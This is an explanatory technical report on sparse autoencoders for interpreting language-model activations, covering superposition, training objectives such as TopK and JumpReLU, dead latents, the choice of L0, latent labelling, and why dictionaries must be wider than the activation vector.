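# Sparse autoencoders for reading model activations, and what their size costs

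## Activations, neurons and features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers hope each item stands for one concept a person can name, such as Arabic script or the language of court cases. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks produce their outputs. Its drawback is the size of the autoencoders. The list usually has many more items than the snapshot has numbers, and a set of autoencoders covering a whole model can have more parameters than the model itself.

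### Where the activations sit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the list. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, or feed-forward layer. Attention carries information from one token's position to another's. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes the values of a row of hidden units, called neurons, from the residual stream and adds a weighted mix of those values back in.

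An activation vector is the list of *d* numbers that the network under study, the target model, computes for one token at one point in its computation. Researchers can take it from the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP neurons. In the residual stream, *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Just as two numbers define an arrow on a sheet of paper, *d* numbers define an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, where arrows still have directions and can still be added.

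These numbers are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. But there is no particular reason to expect a single number in the residual stream to mean anything. Rotating the whole space, and rotating the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, would change the numbers without changing the model's behaviour. The MLP, by contrast, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero). This makes the directions of individual neurons special and may push training towards one property per neuron, so neurons seem the natural place to start.

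### Polysemantic neurons

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found many they could describe, such as curve detectors and a detector for dogs' heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images built to activate it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle feature they all shared. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. Such neurons are hard to label, and they also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one by one.

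Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that larger units are no easier to read, since attention heads are also polysemantic and whole layers are too coarse. Some researchers have since argued that neurons are more readable than these findings suggest, but the original case for sparse autoencoders rested on the view that neurons are hard to read.

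### Two hypotheses

If single neurons are the wrong unit, directions might be the right one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each property of its input as a direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions for whatever properties are present, each scaled by its strength. In symbols,

x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

where x is the activation vector, each g is a direction and each a is a strength, zero for any property that is absent. *Explaining taking features out of superposition* has a homely example: a model might produce the word "prince" because its activations amount to 2 parts "royal", 0.5 parts "male" and 3 parts "young".

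The best-known evidence for linear representation is word arithmetic. In some older language systems, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) adds a theoretical reason. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, and a later layer can pick out a property in one step if that property lies along a direction. The paper also acknowledges that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the properties to be. This is a real weakness, because it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which one team found an apparent counterexample and a second team showed that the representation was linear under a different choice of properties.

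Superposition is the further hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network, which they trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because an active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this happens less when features are rarely active together.

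That result shows that superposition can happen, but not how much of it happens in a real language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later toy experiments suggest that the amount depends on how the network is trained. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), more frequent features tended to be represented better, and changing the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights, changed the degree of superposition.

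Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they first appear. Bricken and colleagues show why with a small calculation. They consider a model with a single on-off neuron and text containing four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Because the second loss is lower, training favours the neuron that fires for two features, even though no directions overlap.

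### Features and latents

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that the target model is thought to represent. Features belong to the target model, and their existence is inferred. The word has caused much confusion, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues did not settle on a definition. They considered any function of the input, which is too broad because "cat plus car" would qualify, and any property a human can understand, which is too narrow because a model may use properties nobody has thought of. They leaned towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

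A latent is one of the autoencoder's hidden units and has its own direction in activation space. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the autoencoder turns an activation vector into a much longer code, nearly all zeros, and then turns the code back into an approximation of the vector. Each entry in the code is the activity of one latent. The number of latents, *m*, is the autoencoder's width, the full set of their directions is its dictionary, and *m*/*d* is the expansion factor, R.

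Many papers also call latents "features", which assumes what the papers are meant to show, that latents match features of the target model. A latent may match one of these features, or it may capture a fragment of one, a blend of several, or a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) gives a good reason to keep the two terms separate. It found that latents from transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, got automated interpretability scores similar to those of latents from trained models.

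### From natural images to language models

The underlying idea comes from neuroscience. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They assumed that a natural image is a sum of a few patterns from a large set, and wrote an algorithm that learned the set by minimising both the error in rebuilding the image and a penalty that rises when many patterns are active at once. Trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest, it learned 192 patterns, most of which were localised, oriented edges much like those the cells respond to. The algorithm also allowed an overcomplete set, which has more patterns than the input has dimensions. A follow-up paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), examined this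 case in detail.

Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the right mix of patterns separately for each image. An autoencoder learns to compute the mix in a single pass, which takes far less computation on large datasets. *Position* (2025), a paper on uses for the technique, traces early sparse autoencoders to work by Coates and Ng in 2011 and Makhzani and Frey in 2014, who trained them directly on images and again found edges.

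*Toy Models of Superposition* gave researchers a reason to apply the method to a network's activations. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI company Conjecture. They began with artificial data, so that they knew which directions the autoencoder should find. They drew twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and built each data point from a few of them. A plain autoencoder with a sparsity penalty recovered the original directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true set. This surprised them, because a network can reconstruct its input well without finding the directions used to build it. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a 2023 replication, confirmed the result.

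The same report was much less conclusive about a real six-layer language model. The diagnostic plots looked so unlike those from the artificial data that the team could not tell whether they had found anything. They did offer "very weak, tentative evidence" that the model had more than 100,000 features, or about 390 for each of the 256 dimensions in its residual stream. That figure is too unreliable to use. Sharkey later regretted publishing it, since many readers had made too much of it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders behind it had not trained for long enough.

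Two papers in the autumn of 2023 made the method work on language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with vectors of 512 and 1,024 numbers. To score latents in bulk, they had GPT-4 describe each latent from text on which it fired. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. On average, the latents scored well above the raw coordinates, random directions and two older statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage was largest in early layers. By layer 4, independent component analysis scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents had hardly any advantage.

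Averages of this kind can give too favorable an impression. The first five latents in one of the dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and the highest-scoring one responded to the number 5 but also, more weakly, to personal names. A second test did not depend on descriptions. The team took sentences such as one in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives someone a snack, and edited the model's activations so that it would predict a different name. Editing along latents took fewer changes than editing along principal components, so the latents partly reflect what the model computes.

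The reconstructions lost a good deal of information, though. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40 (perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token). On MLP neurons, many latents were dead, meaning they never activated. In one dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score.

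Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied a simpler model and devoted much more resources to it. Their transformer had one layer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from those neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 latents (R = 1) to 131,072 (R = 256), and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic in a similar way; the closest match responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

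To check whether the typical latent was that clear, Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored examples from across each unit's range of activity, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one thing if one checks only their strongest responses. The team regarded scores above 8 as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a guess, while the median stretch of latent activity scored 12. He was the only rater, had a stake in the outcome and rated just 162 units, but the gap is very wide, and latents also did better in an automated test. In that test, Anthropic's model Claude used a written description of each unit to pick out the tokens that the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

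Bricken and colleagues checked whether the latents merely reflected patterns in the text. They shuffled the transformer's weights and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new latents fired on single tokens, and they could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the text alone would, but took no position on whether models are fundamentally made of features.

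Their 4,096-latent dictionary recovered 79% of what the MLP layer contributes to the model's predictions, and their 131,072-latent dictionary recovered 94.5%. Each direction in the larger dictionary is 512 numbers long, so the directions alone take up 67 million numbers, for a layer of 512 neurons in a model far too small to be useful. Those numbers have to be trained and stored, and a full account of a large model needs a dictionary for every layer. Conjecture warned in 2022 that the method might need more compute than training the target model itself. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that they had used orders of magnitude less compute than their target models had needed. Both were extrapolating from very small models. How much compute a larger model would require depends on how wide its dictionaries have to be and how fast that width grows with the size of the model.

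## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Researchers fix the width of the dictionary before training starts. The network is simple, with a single hidden layer, and needs no labelled data, but it is hard to train well. A good autoencoder uses few latents on each token and reconstructs the activations accurately, and improving one of these usually worsens the other. Most designs since 2023 are attempts to improve both.

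### Collecting the activations

Training needs a large set of activation vectors from one site in the target model, such as the residual stream after layer 12. Researchers run ordinary text through the target model, whose weights stay fixed, and keep the vector for each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (*Gemma Scope*, 2024) did this for Google's Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each autoencoder. They dropped the vectors for padding and for the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. They saved the rest to disk, which adds its own expense, and shuffled them in buckets of about a million. Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens have related activations, and an unshuffled batch might come almost entirely from one document. The team guessed that a more thorough shuffle would not help much, but did not check.

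The next step is to normalise the activation vectors. Their lengths can differ by several orders of magnitude between layers, so a setting that works at one layer may fail badly at another. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the vectors from a site by one fixed number, chosen to make their mean squared length 1. After training, they folded that number into the autoencoder's weights so that users could feed the autoencoder raw activations. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead scaled each vector separately to length 1, which discards any information in its length.

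### The equations

The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of latent activities f, and then turns f into a reconstruction x̂:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

| Symbol | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| x, x̂ | d | the activation vector and its reconstruction |
| W_enc | m × d | one row per latent, used to detect it |
| b_enc | m | one offset per latent |
| f | m | the activity of each latent, mostly zeros |
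| W_dec | d × m | one column per latent, its direction |
| b_dec | d | a constant vector added to every reconstruction |

The encoder computes a latent's pre-activation by multiplying the latent's row of W_enc by x, entry by entry, then summing the products and adding the offset. The function σ then sets low pre-activations to zero, which makes those latents inactive. In the earliest designs, σ is ReLU, which sets only negative pre-activations to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activity and adds up the results, giving the sum of scaled directions that the linear representation hypothesis describes. For a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, as in Gemma 2 2B, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, W_enc has 16,384 rows and 2,304 columns, and W_dec has 2,304 rows and 16,384 columns.

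The loss that Bricken and colleagues made standard has two parts:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The training loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the latents' activities multiplied by λ, a number the researchers choose. At each step the autoencoder processes a batch of vectors, and an optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used batches of 20,480 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and raised their sparsity penalty gradually over the first 2,000 steps. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and reached the full penalty after 10,000 steps.

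Researchers want to keep the number of active latents small, but penalising that number directly gives the optimiser no slope to follow, because a count changes in jumps and is flat in between. The L1 penalty does have a slope. However, halving every activity and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every direction at length 1, and many later teams have done the same.

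### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a worse fault, which is that it makes active latents too weak. Suppose the dictionary has one latent, its direction is exactly right, and the feature is present with strength 1. The loss is then

(1 − f)² + λf

Suppose a latent with activity f has the loss (1 − f)² + λf, where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. The slope of this loss is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is therefore lowest at an activity of 0.9, even though 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this shrinkage with λ = 1, where the latent's activity falls to one half.

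The same calculation for a feature of strength a gives f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak features lose the largest share of their activity. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.2 loses half its activity and one of strength 0.1 drops to zero. Scaling the activities back up after training only partly fixes this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the penalty can also distort the directions an autoencoder learns, and they found evidence that it does.

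### Measuring the result

Three measures recur in the literature. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance compares the autoencoder's squared error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of x)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a reconstruction no better than the average vector scores 0. Neither measure involves the target model's behaviour, so researchers also run the target model with x̂ in place of x and record how much its next-token prediction loss rises.

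Autoencoders with similar explained variance can raise the loss by different amounts, because a small part of an activation vector may matter a great deal to later layers. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar unexplained variance at the sites they tested, but the rise in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream than for MLP and attention outputs. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers pass on. One layer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it has a limited effect on the loss.

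Some researchers convert the rise in loss into a score called "loss recovered", which is 100% if the loss doesn't rise and 0% if the reconstruction is as harmful as replacing the activations with zeros. The 79% and 94.5% reported for Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries are loss recovered scores. Gao and colleagues object to using this score on the residual stream because replacing the whole stream with zeros is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

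### Deciding which latents are active

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list 13 variants of the basic design. Four of them, all from 2024, change how the autoencoder selects its active latents and avoid most or all of the shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues observed that the encoder both detects which latents should be active and estimates how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated autoencoder uses one calculation to determine which latents are active and another to estimate their strength, and applies the penalty only to the first. The two calculations share their weights apart from a scale factor and an offset for each latent, so the design adds only 2m parameters.

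A yes-or-no answer has no slope either, so the team applied the L1 penalty to the positive part of the number that determines the answer. They also added a third term to the loss, which penalizes poor reconstruction from those numbers alone. With this term, each training update uses up to 50% more compute, so the team gave ordinary autoencoders 50% more latents for a fair comparison. The Gated ones still needed only about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

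Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. This avoids the penalty's shrinking of the remaining activations and lets researchers choose L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. At a given L0, the TopK autoencoder reconstructed better than the ReLU design, by a margin that grew with the number of latents.

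TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of latents for every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead applied the limit to a whole batch, keeping the n × k largest values across its n tokens. Some tokens ended up with more than 80 active latents, while others had only one, notably the start-of-text marker, which carries little information. A token's code should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so after training they replaced the batch limit with a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in a number of batches.

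Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent its own threshold θ and had the autoencoder learn it. Their function, JumpReLU, outputs zero for any pre-activation below θ and leaves higher ones unchanged. The loss penalises the count of active latents itself:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

This brings back the problem of the missing slope. On any one token, a tiny change in θ almost always has no effect, so the slope of the loss with respect to θ is zero. Researchers can instead estimate the slope of the average loss over all tokens. This average changes smoothly because a slight rise in θ switches the latent off on the few tokens where its pre-activation was only just above the threshold.

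They do this with a straight-through estimator, a standard method that computes outputs with the true function and updates with a substitute slope. In JumpReLU the substitute slope is zero unless the pre-activation lies within a narrow window of width ε around θ. Inside the window, the slope with respect to θ is −θ/ε for the latent's activity and −1/ε for the count, because when the threshold rises past a pre-activation, the latent loses an activity of about θ and the count falls by one. If switching the latent off on these borderline tokens would add less than λ to the reconstruction error, the threshold rises. Otherwise it falls. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set ε to 0.001. A much smaller window includes too few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while a larger one gives biased estimates.

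The count provides no slope for the other weights, so they train on reconstruction alone, without shrinkage. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed better than the Gated design at every L0 and at least as well as TopK. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda found that BatchTopK did better than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried on GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK always had the lower reconstruction error, but it caused the smaller rise in loss only at their lowest setting, 16 latents per token. With the original JumpReLU, researchers have to train several autoencoders with different λ to get the L0 they want. He and colleagues, who also chose JumpReLU, trained towards a target L0 instead.

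### Nested dictionaries

All these designs treat the dictionary as an unordered list. This causes trouble when one feature implies another, as "comma" implies "punctuation mark", because a specific latent can take over part of the general one's job (feature absorption). Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in order and trained several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones, like Russian dolls. For nested sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m, the loss is

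L = Σᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖² + αL_aux

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents only, and L_aux is a term that revives dead latents. The earliest latents appear in every term of the sum, so they have to give a rough reconstruction without any help from the rest. This favours general concepts. Later latents can specialise, but they cannot take cases away from the general ones without raising the error of the smaller dictionaries.

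Bussmann and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data in which some "child" features occur only when a "parent" feature is present. In an ordinary autoencoder, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever one of the child features was active. In the Matryoshka version it kept firing, and the learned directions closely matched the true ones. The Matryoshka version reconstructs slightly less accurately and takes modestly longer to train. The nesting also does not make the dictionary stable. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful latents are not guaranteed to reappear in another training run or at another L0.

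### Dead latents and false solutions

A latent that is inactive on a token has no effect on the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for updating it. If it is inactive on every token, it stays inactive and its parameters are wasted. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They also note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in the dictionary that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

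Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. Gao and colleagues instead started training with W_enc equal to the transpose of W_dec, so that each latent initially detects its own direction (the two matrices can diverge afterwards), and added an auxiliary loss. At each step, the autoencoder is also trained to reconstruct the error left by the live latents, e = x − x̂, using only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, usually 512 of them. The squared error of this second reconstruction is added to the loss with a small weight, usually 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient that pushes them to represent what the live ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of the latents in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

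These remedies came from trial and error. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose an explanation for why they are needed. Their simplest example has two features in two dimensions and two latents, of which only the more strongly activated one may fire. The features point along (1, 0) and (0, 1) and never occur together. The ideal solution gives each feature its own latent and has zero error. But suppose that latent 1 fires for both features, with direction (½, ½), and latent 2 is dead. Each feature is then reconstructed as (½, ½), and the total error is 1. While latent 1 still fires for both features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error. Small changes to latent 2 have no effect, because latent 1 still activates more strongly. Training can therefore get stuck with one polysemantic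 latent and one dead one.

Tang and colleagues prove that such traps are common. Any division of the features into groups, with one latent firing for each group and the remaining latents dead, gives such a trap with an error above zero if the encoder can produce that pattern and at least one group has several features. Resampling helps because it moves the autoencoder out of the trap. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the run with resampling reached a lower final loss than the run without it.

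The same paper also shows that when there are more latents than features, many different dictionaries can have zero error, and some of them contain none of the true features. A perfect reconstruction therefore does not prove that an autoencoder has found what the target model represents. The mathematics is simplified, though. It ignores the bias terms and assumes that features are so rare that they nearly always occur one at a time.

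Tang and colleagues propose a partial remedy called feature anchoring, which holds a few latents close to directions that researchers already know. On artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, anchoring raised a TopK autoencoder's recovery of the features that weren't anchored from 84.9% to 87.6%. This small gain requires knowing some of the features in advance. In the same test, the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered no features to the required accuracy, with or without anchoring. That result is hard to reconcile with JumpReLU's good results on language models, and may depend on how the team set up the test.

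### How many latents should be active

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents, although researchers have often treated L0 as a matter of taste, with a lower value giving simpler codes and a higher value better reconstructions. The paper's experiment used artificial activations built from five features in 20 dimensions, with two features active on average. The first feature tended to occur together with each of the others. An autoencoder with L0 = 2 learned all five directions. When L0 was set to 1.8, an autoencoder that started from the correct dictionary moved away from it during training, and its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first.

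This happens because an autoencoder with too few active latents has to leave some features out. Including part of a feature in the latent for another that it often accompanies reduces the average error. When the team made the first feature tend not to occur with the others, the latents acquired a negative component of it instead. Most pairs of topics rarely appear together, so this could affect nearly every latent in a real dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

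In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, setting L0 too low did more harm than setting it too high. With L0 = 18 the autoencoder mixed some features but still learned many correctly, while with L0 = 5 every latent was affected. Autoencoders that started with L0 too low kept many wrong features even after it was raised to 11, but those that started with it too high learned the right ones once it was lowered to 11.

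The same test shows that a common way of comparing designs, plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve, can favor the wrong dictionary. At L0 = 5, the trained autoencoder with its mixed-up latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Much of the evidence for the 2024 designs consists of such plots, which show that the designs reconstruct well but not that their latents are better.

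Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the decoder. Latents that share unwanted components point in more similar directions, so they compute the average similarity between pairs of directions and look for the L0 at which it is lowest. This method found the true L0 on the artificial data. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a labelled concept, also peaked at an L0 of about 200.

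That figure applies only to those autoencoders. For one layer of Gemma, similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0 above 200, so the method is better at ruling out low values than at finding the best one. There may be no single best value, since at L0 = 750 the team saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. Still, many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which by this evidence is too low. JumpReLU may be less prone to this problem, because on the artificial data it reached roughly the correct L0 for a wide range of λ without tuning.

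### Scoring by direction

Every rule for selecting latents uses their pre-activations, which depend on both the length and direction of the activation vector x. Doubling the length of x doubles its product with every row of W_enc. But most recent transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before using it in each layer, so its original length has little effect on their output. Naihin and Stambler (2026) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in *Size Doesn't Matter*. Swapping the directions of two random tokens' activation vectors changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping their lengths.

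They therefore replaced the usual pre-activation with

sᵢ = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, wᵢ) + b_enc,i

where x is the activation vector after subtracting b_dec, wᵢ is the latent's row of W_enc scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree. The autoencoder learns the exponent a. At a = 1 this is the ordinary pre-activation, apart from a constant factor, and at a = 0 length has no influence. Training started at 0 and ended near 0.26. In a version with a separate exponent for each latent, none exceeded 0.5. Since training started at 0, these low values are only modest evidence that length is unimportant.

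The comparison of the resulting latents is more persuasive. With 65,536 latents, the standard and cosine versions both explained about 77% of the variance. But when Naihin and Stambler used the single best latent to predict a labelled concept, average accuracy over eight tasks was 66.7% for the standard version and 81.3% for the cosine version with separate exponents. Most of the standard version's latents fired mainly on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, regardless of what the text was about. The standard version's reconstructions of those tokens were 9.5 times too long, which was not apparent from the overall explained variance.

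Naihin and Stambler recommend cosine scoring as the default for models that normalise in this way, but the benefit varies a lot. It was 3.4 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B, while the standard version did better on sentiment, and the advantage disappeared in the deeper layers of three models with an older kind of normalisation. They have not tried cosine scoring with JumpReLU. In runs without an auxiliary loss, it cut dead latents on Gemma 2 2B from more than half to almost none, but at the middle layer they tested in Qwen3-8B, 72% still died, compared with 83% in the standard version.

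### Labelling the latents

Training gives each latent a direction but no label for what it responds to. To find out, researchers run more text through the target model and the autoencoder and collect passages on which the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues examined passages with varying levels of activity, not only the strongest. There are too many passages for people to read when an autoencoder has thousands or millions of latents, so researchers give them to a language model and ask it for a short description of each latent.

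Researchers test each latent's description by having a second model predict the latent's activity from it, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Naihin and Stambler report that only about a fifth of the latents passed such a test in a sample of 1,000 from each autoencoder. The share was nearly the same for standard and cosine scoring, so the advantage seen in probing did not appear here.

Gao and colleagues identify a bias in scores of this kind. A good description should cover the cases in which the latent fires (recall) and exclude those in which it doesn't (precision), but the usual scores depend mostly on recall. They cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the description "the word stop" scores well despite being much too broad. Measuring precision properly takes a great deal of compute when a model as large as GPT-4 has to make the predictions.

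As a substitute that takes less compute, Gao and colleagues describe latents by patterns of tokens instead of sentences. For each passage on which a latent fires, a program finds the shortest run of final tokens that still produces at least half the original activity, then checks which of those tokens it can replace without switching the latent off. Testing a pattern on new text takes very little compute, so the team could measure both precision and recall. However, a token pattern cannot express an abstract concept. The team expects overly broad descriptions to become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow, because latents in a wide dictionary fire less often and are more specific.

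## Why the dictionary must be wider than the activation vector

Latents beyond the first *d* can look unnecessary, since the vector's own *d* numbers already describe it exactly. The case for them has four premises:

1. The target model represents M features, and M is larger than *d*.
2. Each feature is a direction, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present.
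3. Only a few features, K of them, are active on any one token.
4. A readable decomposition gives each feature its own latent.

Giving each of the M features its own latent takes at least M latents. Since M is larger than *d*, the number of latents *m* must be larger than *d* too. The premises about directions and sparsity explain why an autoencoder might be able to find those latents. A decoder that adds up directions would be unsuitable if activations were not sums of directions, and *d* numbers would not be enough to work out M strengths if most features were active on every token.

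### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Three features have directions g₁, g₂ and g₃ in a plane, each of length 1 and 120° apart. The dot product of any direction with itself is 1, and the dot product of any two different directions is −½, the cosine of 120°.

Suppose an autoencoder with three latents uses these directions as its decoder and the decoder's transpose as its encoder, with σ as ReLU. If all offsets are zero, each latent's pre-activation is the dot product of its direction and x.

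| Features active at strength 1 | Pre-activations | Activities after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| the first | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| the first and second | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the recovery is exact at any strength, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Two latents cannot do this because their activities are never negative, so they can only rebuild vectors in the wedge between their two directions. The wedge is narrower than 180°, so three directions 120° apart do not fit inside it. If negative activities were allowed, any two non-parallel directions could produce every vector in the plane, but two latents would still have to share three features.

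The raw coordinates have the same problem. If the three directions lie at 15°, 135° and 255° to the horizontal axis, the first coordinate is 0.97, −0.71 or −0.26, depending on which feature is active, and the second is 0.26, 0.71 or −0.97. Both coordinates are nonzero for all three features. Some rotations would make one coordinate zero for one feature, but no rotation can give each of the three features its own coordinate when there are only two.

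The dictionary needs to be wider than the activation vector only when there are more features than dimensions. A coordinate that responds to several features is not enough reason to add latents. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles, rotated 45° away from the axes. Each coordinate responds to both features, but rotating the plane back separates them perfectly, so two latents are enough.

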